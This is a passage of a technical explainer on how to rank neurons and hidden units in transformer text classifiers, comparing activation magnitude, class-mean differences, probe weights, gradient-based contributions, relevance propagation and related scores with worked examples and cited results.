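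They then tried to do each task with only the highest-variance coordinate. They fitted a single threshold on training data and gave texts above it one label and texts below it the other. In GPT-2, this worked almost as well as the whole model. Accuracy on film-review sentiment was 91.7%, compared with 91.8% for the full classifier, and the average over the five tasks was 79.7%, down from 81.9%. In BERT, the average fell from 83.6% to 69.4%, and in RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT, it fell from 88.2% to 71.2%.

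Even in BERT, other outliers could classify much more accurately than the largest one. On a task about whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, classifying with the largest outlier alone lost about 22% of the full model's accuracy, while using only the fifth-largest lost 0.6%. Across all coordinates, those with higher variance tended to give more accurate classifications.

Part of the disagreement with the earlier results comes from the definition. A coordinate can be large because of its constant β_j or its factor γ_j. Suppose x_j has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With β_j = 5 and γ_j = 0.2, the activation stays close to 5 on every text. With β_j = 0 and γ_j = 5, it varies widely around 0 and has an average magnitude of about 4. A ranking by summed magnitude puts both kinds of coordinate near the top, but only the second can differ much between classes.

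Rudman and colleagues selected units by variance, so they were looking for units whose values vary widely across inputs. This measure also partly favors units that tell classes apart, because a unit that takes very different values in two classes has a high variance for that reason alone. In GPT-2, fine-tuning raised the variance of the existing outliers and lowered their means, as one would expect if the model had started using them to separate the labels. Checking each outlier against the labels is more sensible than keeping or dropping them all.

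### How much overlap to expect by chance

If the same outliers enter every class's signature, the signatures will overlap more than they would by chance. If two random sets each contain a fraction f of all units, any unit in one set has probability f of also being in the other. The sets therefore share on average a fraction f of their members, and their expected Jaccard overlap is about f/(2 − f).

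Two random top-30% sets therefore share 30% of their members. With 768 units, each set has 230 members, and the two sets have 69 in common. Together they contain 391 different units, so their Jaccard overlap is about 0.18. For the top 100 of 768 units, *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* gives 13 shared units for two random rankings and 1.7 for three. Haider and colleagues found an overlap of more than 60% between the two classes of IMDB film reviews, which is about twice the 30% expected by chance for top-30% sets.

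A few constant units can raise the overlap of smaller signatures a great deal. Suppose m units are large on every text and enter every signature, while the other places go to random units. Two signatures of size k out of n units then share on average

m + (k − m)² / (n − m)

If two classes each have a signature of 50 units out of 768, the signatures share 3.3 units by chance, a Jaccard overlap of 0.03. Ten constant units that appear in both signatures raise these chance levels to 12.1 units and 0.14, even though the other 40 units in each signature still carry no information about either class.

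Overlap can also exceed chance because the classes share a topic. Units that respond to writing about films, for example, should be active on both positive and negative film reviews. Computing a ranking on unrelated texts, such as recipes, can help separate these units from constant ones. Units that also rank near the top there are probably constant, and removing them from the signatures shows how much of the overlap depends on them.

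### Class differences in the worked example

The most obvious repair is to subtract one class's totals from the other's. Another is to average the activations with their signs and compare the averages. For the four units of the worked example, with 100 texts in each class, the results are:

| Unit | Total magnitude, A minus B | Signed mean, A minus B |
|---|---|---|
| u1 | −10 | −0.1 |
| u2 | 0 | 4.0 |
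| u3 | −250 | −2.5 |
| u4 | 350 | 3.5 |

Ordering the units by the size of the difference in totals gives u4, u3, u1, u2. This takes u1 out of the top two but puts u2 last, because its two totals are identical. Ordering them by the difference in signed means gives u2, u4, u3, u1.

The signed comparison is the natural one for the vector that the classification head uses. Because the head computes a weighted sum, the average gap in a class's score between A texts and B texts is

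Σ_j w_cj (mean of h_j in A − mean of h_j in B)

This formula doesn't include magnitudes, so a unit that switches sign can change the score as much as one that switches between 0 and 4.

Signed means can also miss differences between classes. The unit u5 from the previous section takes the value 5 on half of the A texts and −5 on the other half. If it were 0 on every B text, its signed mean would be 0 in both classes, while its average magnitude would be 5 in A and 0 in B. A linear head could not use this unit on its own to separate the classes, but a unit like it in an earlier layer could still matter, because later MLP blocks can respond to large values of either sign. For early layers, the differences in signed mean and in average magnitude are both worth computing.

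Real activations also vary within a class, and a difference in means says nothing about that. Suppose u2 has a standard deviation of 4 within each class and u4 has one of 1. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives

d = |mean in A − mean in B| / standard deviation within a class

which is 1 for u2 and 3.5 for u4. If the activations follow bell curves, the best threshold on u2 classifies about 69% of the texts correctly and the best threshold on u4 about 96%. So u4 is now much the better unit, although u2 still has the larger difference in means.

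Timkey and van Schijndel correct for outliers in a similar way, by standardising every coordinate with its mean μ_j and standard deviation σ_j over all texts:

z_j = (x_j − μ_j) / σ_j

After this step, unit 667 of XLNet averages 0 instead of 180. They tested the correction by comparing the cosine similarity of word vectors with people's judgements of how similar the words are. The correction improved the match in every layer except the early layers of BERT.

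### What signs carry and what magnitudes carry

Unit u2 separates the classes by its sign alone. *The Signs Were Always There* suggests that a good deal of what a real model represents is also in the signs. Its sign-only models kept 56% to 94% of their top-five accuracy, and the full model's first choice remained first on 37% to 65% of prompts. With only the signs of the 800 largest coordinates, that choice was among the top five on 76% to 93% of prompts.

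These results support a limited role for magnitude in choosing units. Eight hundred coordinates are between 16% and 31% of the total in these models, so the result applies to large groups of units. It is no evidence that the ten largest would be enough, and the largest may well be constant outliers. The test also used only 200 prompts per model and the models' ordinary next-token heads, which choose among roughly 32,000 to 262,000 tokens. A classification head with two or four classes may depend on its inputs quite differently.

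The paper also scores how well a coordinate's sign alone marks a concept. Written for two classes, with p_A and p_B as the shares of texts on which the unit is positive, the score is

(1 + |p_A − p_B|) / 2

In the worked example, this score is 1 for u2 and 0.5, the lowest possible value, for the other three units. Signs therefore identify u2, the one unit that the difference in totals missed, but they miss u3 and u4, which are positive in both classes. A simple way to catch all of them is to take signs relative to each unit's average. For example, u4 averages 2.25 over both classes. It is above that on every A text and below it on every B text, so its score rises to 1. *The Signs Were Always There* makes this adjustment when it searches for concepts without labels, because coordinates that are positive for most of the vocabulary would otherwise dominate the comparison.

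One advantage of a large magnitude is a more dependable sign, since a value far from zero is less likely to change sign by accident. When the paper moved from single words to running text, about 58% of coordinates kept the sign they had for a concept, and the ones that flipped were small. However, the sign of a unit like u1 never changes between classes either, so it doesn't help distinguish them.

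### Rankings built to find class differences

Several published rankings start from the labels. The simplest scores a unit by its average in one class minus its average in all the others:

D_c(j) = mean of h_j in class c − mean of h_j outside c

Sorting units by the absolute value of D_c(j) is usually better than sorting by the signed value, because a unit that drops sharply on a class is just as informative as one that rises. In the worked example, sorting by signed D_B(j) puts u3 (2.5) first and u1 (0.1) second, ahead of u4 (−3.5) and u2 (−4).

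*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* introduced a version for any number of classes, which Antverg and Belinkov call "probeless" because it requires no trained classifier. It adds up the differences between all pairs of classes:

r_j = Σ |q_z(j) − q_z'(j)|

where q_z(j) is the average activation of unit j in class z and the sum runs over pairs of classes. This produces one ranking for the whole task. With three classes, a unit that averages 5 in A and 0 elsewhere scores 10, and so does a unit that averages 5 in B and 0 elsewhere. For a per-class signature, D_c(j) is therefore the better choice.

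Another approach treats each unit as a small classifier. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, use it to find "expert neurons" for everyday concepts such as "cat", following a method that Suau and colleagues had developed for steering text generation. For each neuron, they measure its average precision. To compute this, sort all texts by the neuron's activation, highest first. At each text that belongs to the class, note what share of the texts so far belong to it, then average these shares:

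AP_c(j) = (1/n_c) Σ_i (i / r_i)

Here n_c is the number of texts in the class and r_i is the position of the i-th such text in the sorted list. If a class has three texts, at positions 1, 2 and 5, the average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.6)/3, or 0.87. A neuron that sorts the texts at random has an average precision about equal to the share of texts that belong to the class. A neuron counts as an expert if its average precision exceeds a threshold, which Fedzechkina and colleagues varied between 0.5 and 0.9.

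Average precision depends only on the order of the texts, so a neuron's scale makes no difference. This can exaggerate tiny differences in the worked example, where activations have no noise. u1 gets a perfect score for class B because 9.1 is more than 9.0. With a standard deviation of 1 within each class, its score would drop to about 0.52, barely above the chance level of 0.5. The measure also rewards only high activations. u3 scores 0.31 for A because it is low on every A text, so finding neurons like it requires scoring each neuron a second time with its sign reversed.

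Expert sets seem fairly stable. In a pilot study with GPT-2, Fedzechkina and colleagues drew eight samples of sentences for each concept and found a Jaccard overlap of about 0.8 between the resulting sets. Using more than 300 sentences about the concept brought little further gain. They settled on 400 sentences about the concept and 1,000 about other things.

The remaining family of rankings uses linear probes. A probe has a weight θ_cj for each class and unit, and training chooses the weights that minimise

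−Σ log P(correct class) + λ₁ Σ |θ_cj| + λ₂ Σ θ_cj²

The first term rewards correct predictions and the others penalise large weights. The ranking for class c orders the units by |θ_cj|. SYNAPSE, a framework for stress-testing transformer classifiers, uses a probe to rank units for each class in this way.

The penalties affect which units rank highest. If two units carry the same information and need a combined weight of 2, the squared penalty is 4 when one unit has all the weight and 2 when they share it equally, so it favours sharing. The absolute penalty is 2 either way, and in practice it tends to concentrate the weight on whichever unit is slightly better. Under that penalty, an informative unit can rank near the bottom because another one duplicates it. Dalvi and colleagues combined the two penalties as a compromise in the probe-based ranking described earlier.

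Ranking units by probe weight also tends to favour units with small activations, whereas summed magnitudes favour units with large ones. If a unit's activations were ten times smaller, its weight would have to be ten times larger to have the same effect on the probe's output. Standardising the activations before training the probe removes most of this effect.

Combining the per-class weights into one ranking can also cause problems. The original procedure took the same number of units from every label. Antverg and Belinkov describe a case where one label has ten important units and another has two. The first ten places then hold five units from each label, so they include three unimportant units and leave out five important ones. Antverg and Belinkov instead ranked units by their average absolute weight over all labels, which worked better.

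### Separating the ranking from the probe

Researchers usually test such a ranking by training a probe on only its top k units and measuring the accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov's main objection is that this accuracy depends on the quality of the probe as well as the ranking, so a strong probe trained on poorly chosen units can score higher than a weak probe trained on well-chosen ones.

They separated the two by testing every ranking with both a linear probe and a "Gaussian" probe, which assumes that each unit's activations follow a bell curve. The seven rankings were one from each of these probes, one from the probeless formula, the reverse of those three, and a random order. The Gaussian probe's ranking came from adding the most informative unit one at a time. The probes had to identify grammatical attributes such as tense or gender in nine languages, from three layers of a multilingual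 BERT, for a total of 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer.

In almost half of these, the forward rankings beat the random order and the random order beat the reversed rankings, as one would hope. In many of the others, the choice of probe mattered more than the choice of units. Sometimes the Gaussian probe did better with random or deliberately bad units than the linear probe did with its own best ones. In other cases the Gaussian probe broke down, and the linear probe did better than it even when using random units. For small sets, the linear probe was more accurate with the Gaussian ranking than with its own.

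In a control experiment, Antverg and Belinkov assigned random labels to words and checked how well each probe could learn them. The Gaussian probe was better at learning these labels relative to the real task, so some of its accuracy came from memorising words. Anyone who tests a class signature with a probe should therefore use the same probe on random units and on the lowest-ranked ones, and report at least those accuracies.

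They also tested whether the model uses the units that a ranking selects. For a word with one grammatical value, they shifted its top-ranked units towards the average for another value and checked which word the model then predicted. With 50 units from the probeless ranking, shifting Spanish gender in layer 2 changed 49% of predictions, and 37% of all predictions kept the same base word but had the wrong gender. Setting 50 units to zero instead changed about 1%. In multilingual BERT, the probeless ranking was usually the most effective for these shifts, although it had done worse than the others in the probing tests, so the best units for a probe are not always the ones the model relies on most. In a second model, XLM-R, the linear ranking did about as well as the probeless one.

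### Comparing rankings with one another

No one has a list of the units that matter for a concept, so these rankings can't be checked against a correct one. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, confirmed that probe accuracy is a poor substitute for such a list. When they used BERT to identify parts of speech, a probe was right 81% of the time with 30 random units and 92% with the top 30 units in the probeless ranking. With 100 units the figures were 92% and 96%, so by this test a random signature of that size is nearly as good as a ranked one.

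They instead judged each of six methods by its agreement with the other five, measured as the average Jaccard overlap between their top 10, 30 and 50 units. Random selections scored 0.021, almost exactly what the chance formula gives for sets of these sizes. The probeless ranking scored highest at 0.269, followed by the linear probe with both penalties at 0.258. The Gaussian ranking reached only 0.086. In one comparison, the probeless ranking and the probe with both penalties shared 66% of their top units, even though the probeless ranking only subtracts averages and the probe requires training a classifier.

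A constant unit can rank highly even when the ranking method uses class labels, as one of the six methods shows. This method counts a unit as "on" when its activation exceeds a threshold. It then divides the number of texts in the class that turn the unit on by the number of texts that are in the class, turn the unit on, or both. With 100 texts in each of two classes, a unit that is on for all 200 scores 100/200, or 0.5. A unit that is on for 40 texts in the class and none in the other scores 40/100, or 0.4. The constant unit ranks higher, although only the other unit helps tell the classes apart. Fan and colleagues suspect that this method selects units whose activation is always high, and its agreement score was a modest 0.156.

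Agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it may seem. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a group of similar methods can outvote the rest, and that a method that found different but valid units would get a low score. The three methods that agreed most all rely on differences between average activations or on weights that exploit them, so they may miss the same units. The comparison also covered only properties of single words in pretrained models. Nobody seems to have repeated it on the classes of a fine-tuned text classifier.

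One of Fan and colleagues' findings does bear on class signatures, which are normally computed from the last layer. For parts of speech in BERT, the rank-weighted agreement score of the probe with both penalties fell from 0.544 in layer 6 to 0.391 in layer 12, while that of the probeless ranking fell only from 0.550 to 0.515. They attribute the probe's drop to strongly correlated units in the last layer, which make the distribution of weight among those units somewhat arbitrary. A difference in class means is therefore probably the best first choice for a fine-tuned classifier. It takes no more computation than summing magnitudes and requires no decisions about penalties.

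### When a plain activity ranking is enough

Sometimes there is no contrasting set of texts to subtract. A company may have thousands of complaints on file but no comparable set of other messages, or a class may be defined only by what it contains. Ranking units by magnitude is then a reasonable way to describe how the model represents those texts, provided that one also runs general text through the model and marks the units with large activations there too. Wang and colleagues used a version of this check when they skipped neurons that ranked highly on Wikipedia articles.

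A plain ranking is also the quickest way to find the outlier units, and anyone planning to use cosine similarity or standardised scores should find them first. This ranking should pool texts from all classes. The median magnitude is safer than the sum because a few extreme texts can't make a unit's median large.

Activation magnitude has a more direct interpretation for MLP neurons than for residual-stream coordinates, because it determines how much of its fixed vector a neuron adds to the stream. Ranking by magnitude is suitable for finding the neurons that write to the stream when the model processes sports news, including those that also write for business news. Ideally, the ranking uses each activation multiplied by the length of the neuron's vector.

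## Units that are active and units that contribute to the decision

In the worked example, unit u4 averages 4.0 on class A and 0.5 on class B, so it is active on A and its activation differs between the two classes. It may still have no effect on the label, because its effect depends on the weights of the classification head, which none of the rankings described so far use.

### What one unit adds to the gap

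The head's score for a class is a weighted sum of the numbers in the text vector h. Subtracting the score for B from the score for A gives the gap that decides between them:

score_A − score_B = Σ_j (w_Aj − w_Bj) h_j + b_A − b_B

Unit j's term in this sum is (w_Aj − w_Bj) h_j. To interpret it, we have to say what we are comparing the activation with, such as zero or the unit's average on other texts. With r_j for this baseline, the unit's contribution on a text is

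C_j = (w_Aj − w_Bj)(h_j − r_j)

All units' contributions add up to the difference between the text's gap and the baseline's gap. With more than two classes, B can be the highest-scoring other class, or one can replace w_Bj with the unit's average weight over all classes.

Suppose the four units have weight differences of 0, 0.5, −1.2 and 0, and the constants are zero. Taking the average B text as the baseline gives these contributions:

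| Unit | Weight difference | Change in activation, B to A | Change in gap, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| u2 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| u3 | −1.2 | −2.5 | 3.0 |
| u4 | 0 | 3.5 | 0 |

The gap is −4.6 on B texts and 0.4 on A texts, so the classifier labels every text correctly. The signature of class A was {u1, u4}, but neither unit contributes anything. The largest contribution comes from u3, which has the lowest total of the four units for class A. Even the difference in signed means, which is better at finding units that separate the classes, ranks u4 second and u3 third.

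A trained head rarely gives a unit exactly equal weights for two classes, but a small difference has almost the same effect as equal weights. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (2026) combines six ways of scoring units in transformer language models. One of them is the raw activation, which the paper treats as proportional to the unit's importance. In the last layer, this would be correct only if the weight difference had the same size for every unit.

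A unit also has only one activation on a given text, and the head uses it in the scores for both A and B. The class affects a per-class activation ranking only through the choice of texts. If someone swapped the head's two rows of weights, the classifier would swap its A and B predictions and every unit's contribution to the gap between the scores would change sign, but an activation ranking based on true labels would stay the same.

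The choice of baseline can also reverse the sign of a unit's contribution. On an A text, u3 contributes −0.6 compared with zero, 1.5 compared with its average over both classes, and 3.0 compared with its average on B. The last figure is the one that helps explain why the model chose A rather than B. Zero is a particularly bad baseline for large, nearly constant units, which include many of the outliers described earlier. If u1 had a weight difference of 0.1, it would add 0.90 to the gap on A texts and 0.91 on B texts. Measured from zero, it would be the second-largest contributor on A texts, although it would do nothing to separate the classes.

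Contributions take almost no extra computation for the vector that the head uses, because a unit's average contribution over a class can be calculated from its signed class mean, the baseline and the head's weights. Unlike summed magnitudes, contributions also don't depend on a unit's arbitrary scale.

### Low activation as evidence

u3 contributes to class A by being nearly inactive. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, studied this kind of evidence in image classifiers. By their definition, a neuron or an output encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers its activation. In the worked example, the score for A relative to B encodes the absence of whatever activates u3.

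One experiment tested the neurons in the final layer before the classification head. For each neuron, it added a patch that activates the neuron very little to a corner of each of the 100 images that activated it most. In ResNet-50, a widely used image model, this reduced the average activation from 0.18 to 0.03, while random patches only reduced it to 0.16. In VGG19, an older model, the average fell from 2.98 to 0.94, while random patches only reduced it to 2.68.

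Explanations computed on a class's own examples tend to miss such evidence, because a concept absent from those examples has no activity to explain. Hesse and colleagues therefore also compute explanations for a class on examples of other classes. Doing the same for u3 shows how strongly its activation counts against A. With a baseline of zero, u3 adds only −0.6 to the gap on A texts but −3.6 on B texts.

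Overlooking a feature's absence as evidence can leave a model's errors uncorrected. In another experiment, a model learned from images of skin lesions in which every benign lesion appeared with a colourful patch. It then misclassified every malignant lesion that had a patch. Training it to ignore the patch when scoring "benign" raised accuracy on these images to 17%, and training it to ignore the patch for "malignant" as well raised accuracy to 43%. After the first correction, the model could still treat a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. A text classifier could similarly use the absence of team names as evidence for business, but the experiments cover only images.

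### How units in earlier layers affect the gap

Below the vector that the head uses, a unit no longer has a fixed weight for each class. An MLP neuron in the last block adds its activation n_u times its vector v_u to the residual stream. Ignoring normalisation and the pooler, this changes the gap by

n_u Σ_j (w_Aj − w_Bj) v_uj

If v_u is (3, 4) and the weight differences are (4, −3), the sum is 12 − 12 = 0, and the neuron can't directly affect the gap, however active it is. A neuron in an earlier block also changes the inputs to later blocks, and those blocks can amplify or cancel what it added. These indirect effects vary from text to text because they depend on the attention weights and the other neurons' activations.

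The effect of one neuron on another is easier to calculate. According to *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026), what a neuron adds to the input of a later neuron is its normalised activation times a fixed number, which measures how well its output vector lines up with the later neuron's input weights. The paper ranks neurons by how much this quantity varies:

|alignment| × standard deviation of the normalised activation

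A neuron like u1 would score low here even if it were perfectly aligned, because its activation hardly varies.

A unit can also affect a prediction made at a different token. *ADAG* (2026) computed the contribution of every MLP neuron to the prediction of the correct next token in 100 web documents. More than half the time, the first-layer neuron with the largest contribution was at an earlier token than the prediction. A ranking of a BERT classifier's first-layer neurons at the CLS position alone could therefore leave out many neurons that affect the label.

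### Gradient times activation

The gradient of the gap with respect to a unit is the rate at which the gap changes when the unit's activation changes slightly. Multiplying it by the activation's distance from a baseline gives the simplest contribution score for earlier layers:

G_j = (∂gap/∂h_j)(h_j − r_j)

For the vector that the head uses, the gradient is exactly w_Aj − w_Bj, so this score equals the contribution C_j. In other layers, the score is an estimate that treats the rest of the network as linear.

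One forward and one backward pass through the network produce the scores of all units for a text. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the whole ranking costs roughly three times as much as one based on activations. (Wang and colleagues measured a much higher cost for tracing outputs back, but on a model that generates long answers, which probably explains most of the difference.)

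The main weakness of gradient times activation is that the gradient describes only very small changes. Suppose a unit with activation 3 feeds into the tanh of BERT's pooler, and the tanh output has a weight difference of 1 between two classes. Raising the unit from 0 to 3 increases the gap between the classes' logits by 0.995. At 3, however, the tanh has saturated and its slope is only about 0.01, so gradient times activation gives 0.03, less than a thirtieth of the actual increase.

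### Integrated gradients

*Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) presents integrated gradients as a remedy for saturation. Instead of using the gradient at the final activation, this method averages the gradients along a straight path from the baseline to the activation:

IG_j = (h_j − r_j) × average of ∂gap/∂h_j along the path

In the tanh example, averaging the slope at the midpoints of eight equal steps gives a score of 0.995, which is correct to three decimal places. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass, so eight steps take about eight times as much computation as gradient times activation.

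The method also needs a baseline, and it is unclear how to apply the method to hidden units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) notes that it was originally defined only for a network's inputs, and that several later versions for internal units do not necessarily keep its guarantees. *Truth Neurons* (2025), for example, gradually shifts a neuron from its activation on a baseline input to its activation on the actual input.

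The version matters, for example, when the gap is the product of two units, both with activation 1 and baseline 0. If we move one unit at a time and keep the other at 1, each gets a score of 1, so the scores add up to 2 although the gap has changed by only 1. If we move both together, each gets ½, and the scores correctly add up to 1. Products like this occur in attention and in gated MLPs.

### Relevance propagation

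Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the score of one class and distributes it backwards through the network. Each unit passes its relevance on to the units that feed into it, in proportion to what each of them supplied. If unit i has activation a_i and a weight of w_ij to unit j in the next layer, its relevance is

R_i = Σ_j [a_i w_ij / (Σ_i' a_i' w_i'j)] R_j

If a unit with relevance 8 receives 3 from one unit and 1 from another, its relevance is split between them in proportion, with 6 going to the first and 2 to the second. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), the relevances in each layer should add up to the score being explained, and a nonlinear function such as the one in an MLP passes relevance through unchanged.

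The calculation takes about as long as a backward pass and must be repeated for each class. The division is unstable when a unit's inputs nearly cancel. If a unit with relevance 1 receives 5 and −4.9, the inputs get relevances of 50 and −49. Implementations usually add a small number to the denominator to prevent this. Adding 0.1 changes the values to 25 and −24.5, so half of the total relevance is lost. The rules for attention and normalisation are also conventions, and different versions can give very different results.

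The version used may matter less for the top of a ranking. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) ranked the MLP neurons of Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, once by a form of relevance propagation and once by integrated gradients with eight steps. The two rankings shared 44 of their top 50 neurons. The top 35 in each ranking included all 18 neurons that the paper finally identified as important for the grammatical task it studied.

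### Scaling an MLP neuron by its output vector

A cheaper correction uses only the forward pass. It multiplies the magnitude of an MLP neuron's activation by the length of the vector that the neuron adds to the stream, then divides by the length of the whole block's output:

CETT_u = |n_u| ‖v_u‖ / ‖MLP(x)‖

*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this score because a very active neuron with a short output vector may barely affect the result. Like a neuron's contribution, the score doesn't depend on the neuron's arbitrary scale.

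The abbreviation stands for "cumulative errors of tail truncation". Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) originally used the measure in *ReLU² Wins* to find out how many weak neurons a model could skip. They added up the output vectors of all neurons below a threshold and divided the length of the sum by the length of the block's output. In LLaMA-2 7B, the ratio was only 0.2 for the weakest 70% of neurons, and leaving them out reduced performance by about 1%.

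Scoring neurons separately ignores the cancellation between opposing vectors, which the original measure captures because *ReLU² Wins* adds the vectors before measuring their length. In the example used earlier for *RACE*, two neurons add (3, 4) and (3, −4), for an output of (6, 0). Each has a CETT score of 5/6, and the two scores add up to 1.67, so the score isn't a share of the output.

CETT also has no class index and ignores the direction of the neuron's vector relative to the head's weights. A neuron with the vector (3, 4) can have a high score even if the weight differences are (4, −3), in which case it cannot affect the gap directly. Gao and colleagues obtain class information by training a linear classifier on the scores to distinguish a model's correct answers from its false ones. For Mistral 7B, the neurons that this classifier selected predicted false answers to trivia questions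 with 78.4% accuracy, compared with 61.7% for the same number of random neurons. The selected neurons' CETT scores therefore differ between correct and false answers, which is a form of selectivity.

The correction for vector length seems to help only a little. In *Configurable Foundation Models* (2024), removing the neurons with the lowest activations caused almost no loss of performance up to about 70% of all neurons, and ranking by output length instead raised the limit to about 80%. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) found almost no benefit. It used six scores to select neurons, looked for groups of neurons that work together, and compared the results on a measure it calls coverage:

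| Score used to select neurons | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Activation magnitude × gradient | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × gradient | 9.04% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation magnitude × length of output vector | 2.74% |
| Activation magnitude | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation | 2.53% |

The gradient here is that of the log probability of the model's top prediction. Multiplying activation magnitude by this gradient more than tripled coverage, while including the length of the output vector added 0.02 points. The gradient alone did worse than the product, so activation magnitude carries useful information, but mainly in combination with the model's sensitivity to it. The test concerned next-token prediction, so the exact figures may not apply to classifiers.

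### Rankings of hidden units by relevance

Averaging each unit's relevance over the texts of a class gives a ranking for that class that takes the network's weights into account. Hanczar, Zehraoui and colleagues (2020), in *Biological interpretation of deep neural network for phenotype prediction*, did this for a network that classifies tissue samples as cancer or non-cancer from 54,675 measurements of gene activity. The network has hidden layers of 500, 200 and 50 neurons and classified 95.7% of test samples correctly. For each class, they averaged every neuron's relevance over the samples that the network assigned to that class, then ranked the neurons by the absolute value of the average.

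They also chose k in a principled way. The averages in each layer roughly followed a bell curve around zero, so they kept only the neurons whose averages were too extreme to fit it. This left 20, 7 and 3 neurons in the three layers for cancer, and 26, 14 and 4 for non-cancer.

The classification of almost every sample depended on only a few neurons, but these could be very different for two samples assigned to the same class, which the averages do not show. Suppose neuron p has a relevance of 4 on half of the samples and 0 on the rest, neuron q has the reverse pattern, and neuron r has 2.5 on all of them. Neuron r ranks first with an average of 2.5, against 2 for p and q, although it is not the most relevant neuron for any sample. Hanczar and colleagues also found that misclassified samples tended to cluster together, which a class average would not show either.

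Their paper also warns against ranking by weights alone. In a toy network with input values of 2, 0.1 and 2, the second input has the largest weights but little relevance, because its value is low. The third input has the smallest average weight but accounts for most of the output. Ranking by summed activations has the opposite problem, because it ignores the weights.

Navakauskas and Dumpis (2025), in *Wearable Sensor-Based Human Activity Recognition*, removed the sign of each unit's relevance before averaging. They trained three kinds of small network to recognise sit-ups, walking and stair climbing from motion sensors, and picked the best network of each kind. Each had ten hidden units. For every correctly classified test sample, they summed each unit's absolute relevance over time and divided it by the total for all units. They then averaged these shares for each activity.

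With ten units, an equal distribution would give each unit 10%. In the simplest network, one unit had 26% of the relevance for sit-ups and one had 19% for walking, but no unit exceeded 11% for stair climbing. In the gated recurrent unit network, the shares for sit-ups ranged only from 8% to 12%. When shares are this similar, the order of the units may mean little. Because the ranking uses absolute values, a unit that counts against the correct activity on every sample can also rank first for it.

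Relevance can also enter a ranking without any averaging. Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, looked for neurons specific to English, Chinese or Vietnamese in LLaMA2-7B. They ranked neurons by the kurtosis of their relevance, which is high when rare, extreme values dominate:

kurtosis = average of (R − μ)⁴ / σ⁴

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's relevance R on texts in one language. This favours occasional contributors over steady ones. A neuron whose relevance alternates between 1 and 3 has a kurtosis of 1, the minimum. A neuron with a relevance of 200 on one text in a hundred and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of about 98, although both average 2.

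Disabling the neurons chosen for Vietnamese cut accuracy on a Vietnamese test from 37% to 22%, while disabling neurons chosen by how often they activate had no such effect. But disabling the neurons chosen for Chinese cut accuracy on a Chinese test only from 34.7% to 33.1%, whereas disabling the same number of random neurons cut it to 31.7%. It is unclear whether relevance itself or the use of kurtosis caused the weak result for Chinese.

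### Activation and relevance in a controlled comparison

*Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) compares activation and relevance in a simulation where the correct answer is known. The data are random DNA sequences with 32 short patterns, each of which appears in 30% of the sequences. A network layer has one unit per pattern. Half of the patterns affect the true values of four classes, and the network's linear head uses half of the units, but the two halves overlap only partly:

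| Units | Pattern affects the true values | Network uses the unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | Yes | Yes |
| 9–16 | Yes | No |
| 17–24 | No | Yes |
| 25–32 | No | No |

Each unit gets one activation score per sequence but four relevance scores, one for each class. Because the head is linear, the relevance equals the unit's contribution to the class score. The paper subtracts each unit's average relevance over the classes, which removes whatever the unit adds equally to every class score.

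A statistical test checks whether a unit's scores carry information about differences between the classes beyond what the other units provide. With enough data, the test found units 1–16 when applied to activations, but only units 1–8 when applied to relevance. Units 9–16 therefore carry information about the classes without contributing to the network's output.

The paper also tests simply taking the units with the largest average magnitudes, 16 for activation and 8 for relevance. In almost all of the 200 repetitions, both lists included at least one wrong unit. The lists contained only about half of the right units, and increasing the number of sequences from 200 to 4,000 didn't help.

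This result is weaker evidence against relevance than it seems, because the network does use units 17–24. They count as wrong because their patterns are unrelated to the true values. Unused units have a relevance of zero, so every unit on the relevance list contributed to the output. Units 17–24 are therefore correct answers for someone who wants to know how the classifier works, including its mistakes. This argument does not apply to the activation list, which also includes units that the network does not use.

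The simulation also puts ranking by activation magnitude at an unusual disadvantage. All patterns are equally common, so all units have the same expected activation, and ranking by activation amounts to picking units at random. In a real text classifier, activity and usefulness may be related. The rankings also use all sequences together, rather than the examples of each class separately.

### Activity that has nothing to do with the class

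Han, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Contrast-CAT*, show that the baseline also matters in real text classifiers. They argue that much of the activity in these models is irrelevant to the class and distorts explanations even when multiplied by a gradient. For example, in a BERT classifier, the earlier method AttCAT failed to identify "slow" as important for the negative review "It is very slow."

Their method scores tokens, but it builds each token's score from the units. For class score f_c, with A_ij as the activation of unit j at token i in one layer and R_ij as the corresponding activation on a reference text, it computes

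Σ_j (∂f_c/∂A_ij)(A_ij − R_ij)

The method multiplies this sum by the average attention that the token receives, then adds the results over all layers. Each term in the sum is the gradient times the activation for one unit, with a reference text as the baseline. For each class, the method uses 30 reference texts, which are training texts that the model scores below 0.001 for that class.

To test the scores, Han and colleagues removed between 10% and 90% of the tokens, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and measured how far the predicted probability fell. They used four sets of reviews, with 2,000 test texts from each of the three larger sets. A higher figure in this table means a larger drop and therefore a better explanation:

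| Reference texts | Amazon | Yelp | SST2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (AttCAT) | 0.527 | 0.470 | 0.461 | 0.644 |
| Random | 0.513 | 0.496 | 0.433 | 0.634 |
| Same class | 0.144 | 0.159 | 0.089 | 0.124 |
| Other class | 0.703 | 0.687 | 0.654 | 0.738 |

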